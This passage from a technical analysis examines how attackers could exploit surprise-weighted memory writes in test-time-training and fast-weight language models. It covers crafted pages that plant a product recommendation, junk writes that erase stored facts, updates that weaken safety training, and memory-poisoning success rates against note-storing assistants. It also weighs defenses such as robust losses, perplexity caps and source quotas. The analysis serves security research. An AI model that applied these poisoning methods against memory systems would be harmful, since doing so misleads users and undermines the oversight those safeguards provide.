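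Adding a shared limit for all clients who hadn't logged in fixed the delays. The 99th-percentile response time for honest requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the shared limit made these clients compete with one another, which separate allowances avoid. The system now turned away 52.1% of cloud requests from honest clients without a login, up from 2.8%, and gave them the small model's answer instead. The researchers estimated that overall accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

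A per-user allowance would help even less against a hostile web page, because the model reads the page in the user's session and the updates it triggers count against that user's allowance. The limit would have to apply to each document instead, but an attacker can publish as many documents as they like.

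## What a forced write changes in later answers

Someone who wants a shopping assistant to recommend a particular firm gains nothing from a large write unless the assistant later names that firm. How much a write changes an answer depends on its direction as much as its size, and the surprise score measures only the size.

### The effect of one write on one answer

Suppose a model takes one training step on a text z, with step size η, and a user later asks a question whose answer is y. Let g(z) be the negative gradient of the loss on z, which is the direction to move the weights to fit the text better. Let g(y) be the gradient of the answer's log probability.

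1. The step changes the weights by η × g(z).
2. A small change in the weights alters the log probability of y by about the inner product of that change with g(y). (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.)
3. Substituting η × g(z) for the change gives the effect of the write:

change in log P(y) ≈ η × g(z) · g(y) = η × size of g(z) × size of g(y) × cosine

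The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Hu and colleagues use this approximation to justify TLM.

Suppose g(y) has size 1 and the step size is 0.1. A page of gibberish whose gradient has size 10 and a cosine of 0.01 with g(y) raises the answer's log probability by 0.01. A plain sentence praising the firm, with a gradient of size 1 and a cosine of 0.5, raises it by 0.05. The gibberish causes a write ten times as large but raises the log probability only a fifth as much. TLM's perplexity weighting would make the gibberish write even larger without changing its cosine with g(y).

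Even the better write does little on its own. An increase of 0.05 in log-probability raises an answer's probability from 1% to about 1.05%. Getting it to 50% would take an increase of 3.9, or 78 such writes if the gradients stayed the same.

Weight changes from unrelated texts normally have very small cosines with each other. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions mixed with invented facts, such as that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky. The total weight change from an invented fact had a cosine of 0.003 with the change from the ordinary training. Between two successive blocks of ten presentations of the same fact, the cosine was 0.88. If single gradients behave similarly, a text on an unrelated subject needs a gradient about 290 times as large to reinforce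 the target fact as much as stating it would.

In a linear memory, the effect of a write on later answers can be calculated exactly. To read from the memory, the model turns a later token into a query, a list of numbers used like a key, and the memory returns a value for it. A write with key k changes the value returned for query q by 2 × step size × recall error × (k · q). In the earlier meeting room example, suppose the contradiction has a recall error of 2 and the step size is 0.5. If the later question produces a query identical to the key, the returned value moves by 2, which is a complete reversal. If the overlap k · q is only 0.1, it moves by 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for deeper memories with a linear last layer, where the overlap between processed versions of the key and query replaces k · q.

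Trained models may not look things up this way. When Liu and colleagues replaced every query with the same token's key, a language model's perplexity was 16.18, compared with 16.43 for the normal version. A model that works equally well without separate queries is probably not retrieving stored facts by matching questions to them. An attacker could therefore store a false statement under the right key, and the question might still never retrieve it.

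### TLM's evidence from honest questions

TLM trains on people's questions to improve its answers, which relies on the inner product of the question's gradient and the answer's gradient being zero or positive. Hu and colleagues measured this product on Llama 3.1 8B with 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs. It was non-negative in 98.75% of cases and averaged +5.60.

This is good support for training on honest questions, but it isn't evidence about hostile text. The pairs came from ordinary subject datasets, and Hu and colleagues assume a non-negative product only where the question and answer are closely related in meaning. An attacker can look for text outside that range, so a high success rate on honest pairs places no limit on the worst text someone could write.

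The attacker also chooses the target. A text might have a negative product with the right answer or a positive product with a wrong one, and the measurement covers neither case. An honest question about peanut allergies may also raise the probability of several answers about allergies, some of them false. Measuring only the correct answers can't show whether the update raised their probability more than that of the false ones.

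The average also doesn't show how closely the gradients align. If both gradients had a size of 10, a product of 5.60 would mean a cosine of only 0.056. If the gradients were smaller, the same product would mean a higher cosine.

### Why a lower loss doesn't mean the model can use the text

A forced write can make the right answer more probable without making the model give it. Song and colleagues taught made-up access codes to three sizes of Qwen3. After one update, the loss on the answer to a direct question fell by 0.50 to 0.67, making its tokens 1.6 to 2 times as probable, but none of the models gave the right code to any of 48 questions.

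Under greedy decoding, which Song and colleagues used, the model always produces the most probable token, so the right token can become more probable without changing the output. If the right first digit has a probability of 5% and a wrong one has 40%, doubling the right one to 10% changes nothing in the output. With random sampling, the right digit would appear more often, but the whole correct code would still be rare.

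When the loss on a code is computed, the model also gets help that it won't get later, because it sees all the correct earlier digits before predicting the next one. In use, it has to produce those digits itself, and after one mistake it predicts the rest from a wrong digit. A model that gets each of six digits right half the time, given the correct ones before it, will produce the whole code about 1.6% of the time.

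Corrections also failed when Song and colleagues gave the model an old code and then a corrected one. After a single update on the correction, the model gave neither code in all 72 tests. A memory that stored the facts as text gave only the corrected code in 68 tests and both codes in the other four. This suggests that an attacker who wants to plant a fact would prefer an assistant that keeps written notes.

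Song and colleagues, though, updated small add-on weights in models that nobody had trained to read from them, which put those models at a disadvantage. In Titans, the outer loop adjusts the slow weights so that what the memory stores is useful later, which might make one write affect later answers more. But a lower inner loss doesn't reliably mean better performance, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse as extra steps lowered it.

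### The SR-TTT case

Swamynathan traced surprising text from the write rule to the answer. The design, SR-TTT, combines fast weights with a cache. A filter selects tokens whose associative loss is above a smoothed 95th percentile, and the cache stores exact copies of them. The model attends to the cache, multiplies the result by a learned factor, and adds it to the output of the fast weights.

Swamynathan has retracted the large gains reported in the first version of the paper. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the cache had appeared to raise exact recall of a hidden pass key by 23 percentage points when the key was halfway through, and by 20 points when it was three-quarters of the way through. Because of an indexing error, the software graded the model on the token it had just read instead of the next one, so copying the input earned full marks. To confirm this, Swamynathan trained a model on texts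 from which the answer could not be worked out, and the faulty test scored it at 100% within 100 training steps. The cache had also let the model see later parts of the text, including the answer.

With the errors fixed, the model without a cache and two versions with one were each tested in 750 trials, and none produced a complete pass key. This was partly because the filter kept almost none of the digits when they came early in the text. Swamynathan saw the same bias during training. As the key moved towards the beginning, the share of its digits that the filter would have chosen fell from about 38% to 7–9%.

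Swamynathan then removed the storage problem by putting every digit into the cache by hand. This is the best outcome an attacker could get from a forced write, yet the models still produced no correct key in 450 trials per version. At the text length it had trained on, the better version got 17.4% of individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. At that rate, it would get all eight digits right about once in a million attempts.

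Several things went wrong after storage. Extra training raised the share of attention on the correct cache entry only from 6% to 15%, and accuracy hardly changed. The learned factor then shrank the cache's contribution to about 8% of its size. The entries also carried no position information, so the model had no good way to tell the first digit from the fifth.

Some of these faults are specific to this design, not to surprise-based memory in general. A cache of exact copies also stores text differently from fast weights, and getting a model to recall one firm's name is an easier task for an attacker than getting it to recall eight digits in order. The experiment used models with only 15.8 million weights, one training seed and one type of target. It shows that storing a text and using it are separate problems, but not how often a large model would fail to use what it had stored.

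### Canaries that a model memorises but seldom repeats

Privacy researchers have tested that separation on much larger models. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles with canaries mixed in, then had it write new reviews or articles. They tried to detect which canaries had been in the training data, first from the probabilities the model assigned to the canaries and then only from the text it wrote. The table gives the results for film reviews on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each canary used in training appeared 12 times.

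| Canary | Detection from the model | Detection from its writing |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary review | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Invented text with a perplexity of 250 | 0.999 | 0.620 |

The stranger canary was easier to detect from the model itself but harder to detect from the text the model wrote. Meeus and colleagues then raised the perplexity as far as 100,000, about the level of random tokens. Detection from the model kept improving, while detection from its text eventually fell to about the level of guessing.

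Their explanation is that each odd word in the strange text has become more probable after the odd words that precede it, but those rarely come up when the model writes an ordinary film review. The same should apply when a user asks a normal question after the model has read a page of gibberish.

Canaries were easier to detect from the model's writing when they began like a normal review and turned strange later. Detection reached 0.760 for canaries with 30 ordinary words at the start, compared with 0.673 for canaries of the same overall perplexity that were strange throughout. The model still hardly ever repeated long stretches of the canaries. The evidence lay mostly in slight changes to which words appeared next to each other, a much weaker effect than making the model give a chosen answer.

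A later study, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), both supports and corrects this. The researchers had a model write canaries at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes word choices less predictable. They planted the canaries in a collection of company emails and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on them. The most unpredictable canaries were the easiest to detect in the fine-tuned model. But when the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, it did best on canaries written at moderate temperatures.

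Tokens drawn completely at random should have higher perplexity than high-temperature text, but with fewer than 30 repetitions they were harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues also trained a second model on the first one's writing and used it as a more sensitive detector. With it, they found strong traces of the high-temperature canaries, so a weaker detector probably explains part of why the 2025 study's results were close to guessing. A trace that only another trained model can find is of little use to someone who needs a shopping assistant to name a firm.

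What the model has to predict may matter more than how often it sees the text. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to include a four-digit code in their replies. They showed the code in the input in one condition and hid it in the other. They later asked for the code without showing it, and ranked it by probability among all 10,000 possible codes.

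A 20-billion-parameter model typically ranked the right code first after 16 appearances if the code had been left out of the input. When the input had contained the code, its typical rank was still worse than 4,000th after 64 appearances, little better than chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when given an input with a different code, it copied that one every time.

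This finding suggests that repeating a claim down a page is a poor way to plant it, because updates on the later copies may mostly strengthen the model's tendency to copy. The comparison is imperfect because the models tested trained only on their replies, whereas a model that learns from a web page may also train on the first mention, when there is no earlier text to copy.

In a model that reads screenshots, codes that appeared only once in training were easier to recall when other codes appeared many times. At a constant learning rate, eight appearances near the end of training left a much stronger memory than eight near the beginning, but when the learning rate shrank over time, the early appearances left the stronger memory. Titans varies its step size from token to token, so an attacker can't assume that the latest text has the most influence.

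### When surprise does spread to other answers

The best evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and trained a model separately on each. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion.

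The less probable the keyword was before training, the more it spread to unrelated questions on the same theme. Across three families of models, this spread was common when the keyword's probability had been below one in a thousand and rare when it had been higher. Three presentations, with 20 training batches between them, were enough for the pattern to appear. Putting the same texts in the context window caused much less spread.

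Surprise seems to cause at least part of this spread. When the researchers rewrote the most disruptive texts to lead up to the keyword more gradually, the models still learned them, but the spread fell by a median of 75% in one model and 50% in two others. So a rule that writes more when a word is improbable would favour some of the texts most likely to affect other answers.

An attacker could use this to promote a firm's name. If the name spread as "vermilion" did, it might come up in many conversations about shopping, so the attacker wouldn't have to predict the exact question. The attacker would still be far from controlling the model's answers. Sun and colleagues measured how many times more probable the keyword became, and a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand is 100 times more probable but will still almost never appear.

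A forced write also lasts longer and spreads further if the text makes sense. In the 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, the model remembered some keywords from the invented facts for more than 10,000 further training steps. When the same words were scrambled, it forgot them much faster, and they affected its answers to other questions less. Scrambled text presumably has at least as high a perplexity as the original. A rule that weights text by perplexity may therefore give the most weight to text the model soon forgets, while an attacker does better with a clear, grammatical falsehood.

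### Planting an answer and damaging the rest

Song and colleagues eventually made a model recall its codes by updating it much harder. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 72.9% of direct questions correctly, and 54.2% of reworded ones. But its pass rate on checks of unrelated behaviour fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. An attacker who planted a firm's name this way would probably be found out, because the assistant would get almost everything else wrong.

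The trade-off has a simple mathematical reason. The effect on a chosen answer grows in proportion to the size of the write and depends on its direction. Damage to what the model already does well grows faster. Near a minimum of the loss, small changes in different directions have almost no first-order effect, and the increase in loss is about

½ × curvature × (size of the weight change)²

where the curvature measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum.

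In the earlier example, the gibberish had a gradient of 10 and the sentence had a gradient of 1. If the curvature is the same in both directions, the gibberish does 100 times as much damage while moving the chosen answer a fifth as far. A large gradient is therefore useful to an attacker who only wants to make the model worse, even if it is poorly aimed at any particular answer. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, because real curvature varies a great deal and some large changes are nearly harmless.

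An attacker can use junk writes to displace what a fast-weight memory holds, such as a peanut allergy, without knowing what is stored or under which key. Suppose keys have 64 numbers and length 1. Two random keys then have a typical overlap of 0.125. With a step size of 0.5 and a recall error of 1, one junk write shifts the value returned for an unrelated stored key by about 0.125. A hundred such writes in random directions would shift it by about 1.25, more than the length of the stored value, if nothing restored it in between.

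Damage can extend to a model's safeguards. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless examples with unusually large gradients can weaken a model's safety training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that updating a model while it is in use can weaken its safeguards. Neither effect requires the model to remember a particular sentence, so the recall failures in the access-code and pass-key experiments don't show that a model is safe from them.

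## Other write rules and filters, and what they cost

Attackers can get some text into any memory that learns from strangers. The fourth claim is that surprise-based write rules make this easier. Testing that claim requires comparing them with rules that ignore surprise or limit its effect.

### Writing equally on everything

If a memory writes equally on every token, the amplification ratio is always 1, so neither gibberish nor contradictions can raise it. The attacker can still supply more text. An assistant that reads one long web page to answer a short question takes nearly all its text from the page's author. Uniform writing also doesn't check content. In the experiment with planted lies, the control model trained on randomly chosen claims and still came to prefer 88.9% of the lies about known facts.

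Updating the memory on every chunk would reduce accuracy for honest users little or not at all. In Sim's largest model, the average loss per token on Python code was 1.384 with an update on every chunk, 1.576 with the surprise gate, and 1.625 with updates on a random half. The gate therefore improves on random selection by much less than it loses by skipping updates. Updating on every chunk does take more computation, at 3 units per chunk in the memory layer compared with 2 for the gate.

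Even if the memory updates equally often, tokens with larger errors still cause larger writes because their gradients are larger. A designer could scale every gradient to the same length, but the updates would then damage facts the memory already stores. For example, if a one-weight memory holds 1.99 and the right value is 2, a fixed step of 0.5 moves it to 2.49.

Another way to equalise the writes is to use a dot-product loss, which adds each value without checking what the memory already returns. Mamba-2 works this way, while Gated DeltaNet has a similar update that also subtracts what the memory already returns for the key. In the results that Behrouz and colleagues list, the two models have almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text with 1.3 billion weights (16.56 and 16.42), but on tests that hide one item in a long text, Mamba-2 averages 52.0% and Gated DeltaNet 75.8%. The error term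 that an attacker can exploit therefore seems to matter a good deal for recall.

### The noisy TV

Researchers who build curious agents ran into the problem of worthless surprise decades ago. A curious agent is a program that explores because it is rewarded for finding things it can't predict. If it finds a television showing random static, it may stay there indefinitely, since static never becomes predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

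*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. A prediction error alone doesn't show which kind is present. The first remedy, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to 1991, was to reward the agent when its errors shrink over time. The agent then gets no reward for watching TV static, because its predictions of the static never improve.

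*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards in a grid of 900 cells. The outcome is predictable in 450 of them, while noisy cells show 200 random bits on every visit. The best possible prediction for the noisy cells is to guess one half for every bit, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the agent with the original reward for error had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, so it had learned almost nothing about them. With the 1991 remedy, the average error on those cells was 2.94.

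Hou and colleagues prove that a single comparison of the error before and after learning can show a negative improvement even when the model has learned something. They therefore train a second network to estimate the earlier model's expected error, and subtract the current model's error from that estimate. They measure the current model's error on a new observation before the model trains on it.

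### Loss improvement as a write rule

The new observation is essential because a memory can reduce its error on noise just by storing it. In the linear memory with keys of length 1, a write with a step size of 0.25 halves the recall error. The loss is the squared error, so it falls by 75%, whether the token is a useful fact or a random character. Ranking tokens by this improvement therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their original loss, and an attacker who raises a token's loss also raises its improvement.

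Sim tested choosing chunks by their improvement on the same text, using the smallest model and 2,000 samples. Choosing the half of the chunks whose inner loss fell most gave a next-token loss of 1.988, compared with 1.995 for random choice and 1.950 for the near-ideal choice. Sim reports that the method captured 90.5% of the ideal gain over random choice, but these losses give only 16%. The higher figure is consistent with a comparison against no updates instead. In the main test, which used more samples, choosing by raw loss captured 49% of the gain over random choice for the same model.

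The method also saves no computation, because the model has to make an update before the improvement can be measured. A service could undo the updates that didn't help, but it would already have used the computation to make them.

Choosing writes by how much they improve next-token prediction looks more useful against noise. Sim's shuffled code had a loss of 6.38, compared with 2.32 for normal code, so a rule that favors high next-token loss would rank the shuffled code first. PonderTTT's updates lowered the loss by 0.05 on the shuffled code and 0.35 on the normal code, so a rule that favors improvement would rank the shuffled code last.

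Such a rule would still admit text that is both new and easy to learn. If a page states one false claim in ten wordings, learning from the early ones should improve the model's predictions of the later ones. The rule would therefore stop gibberish but admit a clear, grammatical falsehood, which is better than gibberish for planting an answer.

It would also reject some of what people most need a memory to store. A door code is as random as static, and learning it doesn't help the model predict any other text. A curious agent loses little by ignoring data with no pattern to learn, but an assistant may need to remember those four random digits for its user.

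### Limiting the effect of a large error

A robust loss lets the error grow without letting the write grow with it. Behrouz and colleagues use one, the Huber loss, in a model called Yaad, part of their MIRAS work on alternatives to the squared error. For an error a and a threshold δ, the loss is:

½a² if the size of a is at most δ, and δ × (size of a − ½δ) otherwise

This loss is half the squared error below the threshold δ, where its gradient grows in proportion to the error. Above δ, the loss is linear, so the gradient stays at δ. The table compares this loss with the squared error and with the loss in Moneta, another MIRAS model, which uses the cube of the error. Gradients are scaled so that a new fact gives a gradient of 1, δ is set to 1, and the error is in only one number of the value.

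| What the model reads | Squared error | Huber | Cubed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The opposite of a stored fact | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A new fact with a value three times as long | 3 | 1 | 9 |

With the Huber loss, neither contradictions nor unusually long values cause larger writes than new facts do. But crafted tokens can still cause larger writes than familiar text. Suppose one crafted token has an error of 10 and the other 99 tokens have errors of 0.1. With the squared error, the crafted token causes 50% of the writing. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 reduces that to 9%, which is still nine times the token's share of the text. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, leaves the attacker the same advantage.

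An attacker can make up for the limit by repeating the false statement. If fully reversing a stored fact takes a change of 2 and each write can supply only 1, the attacker includes the statement twice. These models process text in chunks, so both copies can count in full even if they are close together.

Yaad computes its threshold from the token, just as Titans computes its step size, so an attacker might find words that raise the threshold. When Behrouz and colleagues tried a threshold that doesn't depend on the input, the average score on language tasks fell from 53.98 to 52.19. Using only the squared error gave 53.04. The input-independent threshold, which is the hardest version to manipulate, did slightly worse than having no robust loss, although nobody designed the test with an attacker in mind.

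Yaad has no obvious drawback for honest users. It averaged 92.9% on the hidden-item tests, against 92.1% for Memora, a related model that uses squared error. Moneta did best, at 93.5%, and Behrouz and colleagues say its loss and forgetting method make it more robust to noise. But its cubed error would give contradictions the largest advantage of the three, so a designer who chose by benchmark score alone could easily pick the model most exposed to forced writes.

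Behrouz and colleagues say in their plain-language article that Yaad avoids overreacting to a single typo in a large document. They also say that a banana peel in a financial report deserves priority in memory. Both are isolated items with large errors, and the size of the error doesn't indicate which one the reader needs.

### Refusing improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks text that is too improbable under the model. TLM skips text with a perplexity below 20 and gives the rest more weight as perplexity rises. With a filter capped at 200 added, TLM trains the model only on text with a perplexity between 20 and 200.

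The cap helps a lot against extreme noise. In the earlier example, one crafted text with a perplexity of 3,000, mixed with 99 honest texts at 30, accounted for about 99% of the total gradient factor, which grows with the square of perplexity. If the attacker has to stay at 200, the crafted text contributes 40,000 and the honest ones 99 × 900, or 89,100. The attacker's share falls to 40,000 ÷ 129,100, or about 31%, which is still 31 times their 1% share of the texts.

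Changing the training objective would do more. Feng and colleagues' version of TLM used log-perplexity as the objective, which makes the factor only proportional to perplexity, so the crafted text would take 200 ÷ 3,170, or 6.3%. Dropping the weights would reduce that to 1%. Honest users would lose little, since the cutoff and weights together improved Hu and colleagues' scores by at most 5.1%.

The filter doesn't even keep random characters out, because it averages over the whole text. If the attacker's false statement has a perplexity of 20 and random tokens have a perplexity of 100,000, about 27% of the tokens can be random before the average reaches 200. Scoring short windows separately would catch a solid block of noise, but would also reject more of the honest text.

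### Which honest text a perplexity filter refuses

Sim's results on programming languages show how high benign text can score. The memory layer was trained only on Python. The table gives the smallest model's losses as perplexities.

| Language | No updates | Updates on every chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 5.6 |
| Java | 23 | 5.9 |
| JavaScript | 24 | 6.2 |
| Go | 460 | 11 |

A cap of 200 would block updates on typical Go code, which scores nearly as high as shuffled Python (about 590), even though Go benefits most from the updates. These are small models based on GPT-2, and Go would be ordinary text for a current model. But a cap could still block useful updates on a programming language released last month or a human language with little text online.

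Hu and colleagues designed TLM to help with this kind of material, including specialist terms, dialects and slang. A strict cap would exclude some of the text the model was meant to adapt to.

A perplexity cap is more likely to refuse a short text than a long one for containing a new term. Suppose a new drug's name takes five tokens with a surprisal of 11.5 nats each, and every other token has 2.5. In a 500-token article, the name raises the perplexity only from about 12 to 13. In a 20-token note recording a patient's dose of the drug, the perplexity is about 116, so a cap of 100 would refuse the note but admit the article.

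In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on assistants that store text notes. They used GPT-2 to score each note and discarded any that scored above a cap. Lowering the cap from 200 to 75 cut their attack's success rate from 88% to 40%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%, slightly more than doubling the share of wrong answers.

Perplexity filters can also miss harmful text completely. Feng and colleagues tested whether a chat user could weaken a model's safeguards through the updates it made on the user's messages. The updates raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points across four models. On the model they checked, a perplexity-based detector flagged none of the successful attacks, while a safety classifier that screened the messages' content flagged every attack before its final request. But a classifier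 that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag a page that praises a particular shoe shop.

Feng and colleagues also compared two thresholds for TLM's updates, and attack success changed by at most 4 percentage points. This doesn't show that surprise hardly matters, because both settings gave more weight to the more surprising messages, and the higher threshold skipped no more than 2% of messages. Otherwise, the higher threshold mainly divided every weight by the same number, which their optimiser, a variant of Adam, largely cancels out.

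### Random and combined rules

Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing among several selection rules at random, or combining them, so that an attacker can't tune inputs to a single rule. In their experiments, optimising the poisoned images for longer didn't make random choice pick more of them.

A partly random rule gives only partial protection, and the amount depends on how the rule works. Suppose an attacker supplies 10 of 100 chunks, all with the highest scores, and the model updates on 50 of the 100.

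- If the 25 highest-scoring chunks get updates and the model picks another 25 at random, all 10 crafted chunks still get in. The ratio is 2, the same as with a pure surprise rule.
- If the model flips a coin for each chunk to decide whether to use the surprise rule or a random choice at the same rate, a crafted chunk has a 75% chance of an update, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

The first version works better when updates are scarce. If only ten chunks get updates, a pure surprise rule gives all ten to the attacker. Choosing five of them at random instead lowers the attacker's expected share of updates to about 53%.

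Combining several scores helps only if they give different results for the crafted inputs. Zhi and colleagues tuned their images to raise entropy, but in the first round a rule that selects for low top probability picked 95.8% of them, compared with 89.4% for the entropy rule, so adding it would not protect the model. A rule that selects for a small gap between the two most likely classes picked only 32.4%. An attacker who knew about that rule could tune images to it as well, though satisfying several rules at once would presumably be harder.

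Adding randomness to a write rule reduces the benefit that honest users get from the surprise score. That benefit was small on Python, but Sim's gate beat random choice by a much larger margin on languages that the memory layer had never trained on.

### Selecting by meaning

Some assistants that store notes use a language model to select and rewrite what they keep. Unlike a surprise score, this selection can depend on what the text means. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems against older attacks and a new attack they built to get past the selection. The table gives the success rates for a personal assistant. AgentPoison is one of the older attacks.

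| Memory | AgentPoison | The new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stores everything | 72% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 95% |

Selective storage nearly eliminated the older attack in two of the three systems, so a designer who tested only that attack would have thought the problem was solved. The new attack still succeeded at least 83% of the time. It also succeeded 77–89% of the time when another language model rewrote both the notes and the users' questions.

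The choice of model made a larger difference in a test on Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 both decided what to store and wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. With five of the six other models, it succeeded at least 84% of the time. When Claude only answered questions from notes that a separate system had stored, the success rate was 88%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help more when a model decides what to remember than when it uses what it remembers.

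These results don't transfer directly to fast weights, which store no readable notes, but they suggest that a capable model could screen text before a fast-weight memory learns from it. This would require a second model to read all the text, whereas much of the appeal of a surprise score is that it takes almost no compute.

### Limits based on who supplied the text

A service can often identify where text came from even when it can't assess the content. It could let the user's own messages update the memory while using web pages only to answer the current question.

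Feng and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which models answered the attacker's messages but updated on other text. They measured how often at least one of ten sampled answers complied with the final harmful request. Learning from the attacker's messages raised this rate by 16–31 percentage points over a model with no updates. With the substitute text, the rate stayed within 11 points of the no-update model's. Most of the extra risk therefore came from learning from the attacker's messages, not just from having them in the conversation.

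Blocking memory writes from outside text would make a memory meant for long documents less useful, because most of those documents come from other people. A user who asks about a 300-page contract needs the model to remember the contract. The service could store what the model learns from outside text in a separate set of fast weights and erase them when the task ends. That would protect later sessions, but not the answers about the document itself.

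A milder limit is to give each source a quota of writing. If every document gets the same quota, attackers can exploit short pages. With nine honest documents of 10,000 tokens each and one crafted page of 100, the crafted page gets 10% of the writing with 0.11% of the text, about 90 times its share. Making quotas proportional to length keeps each document's share of the writing at or below its share of the text. Surprise can still decide which passages within a document get the most writing, but a crafted page can't take writing from other documents. The drawback is that an honest document full of new information gets no more writing than an equally long one full of boilerplate.

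Quotas work only if the service can tell sources apart. Wang and colleagues point out that in a workplace assistant with a shared memory, a coworker's message may come from a stolen account. A user may also paste a stranger's text into a message, which makes the text look like the user's own.

Fast weights make the separation even harder, because in one version of Titans attention has already mixed nearby text into each token. Even if the service blocks every write from a web page, writing the user's next sentence can store some of the page in memory. A reliable limit would have to control what tokens can attend to as well as which tokens cause writes.
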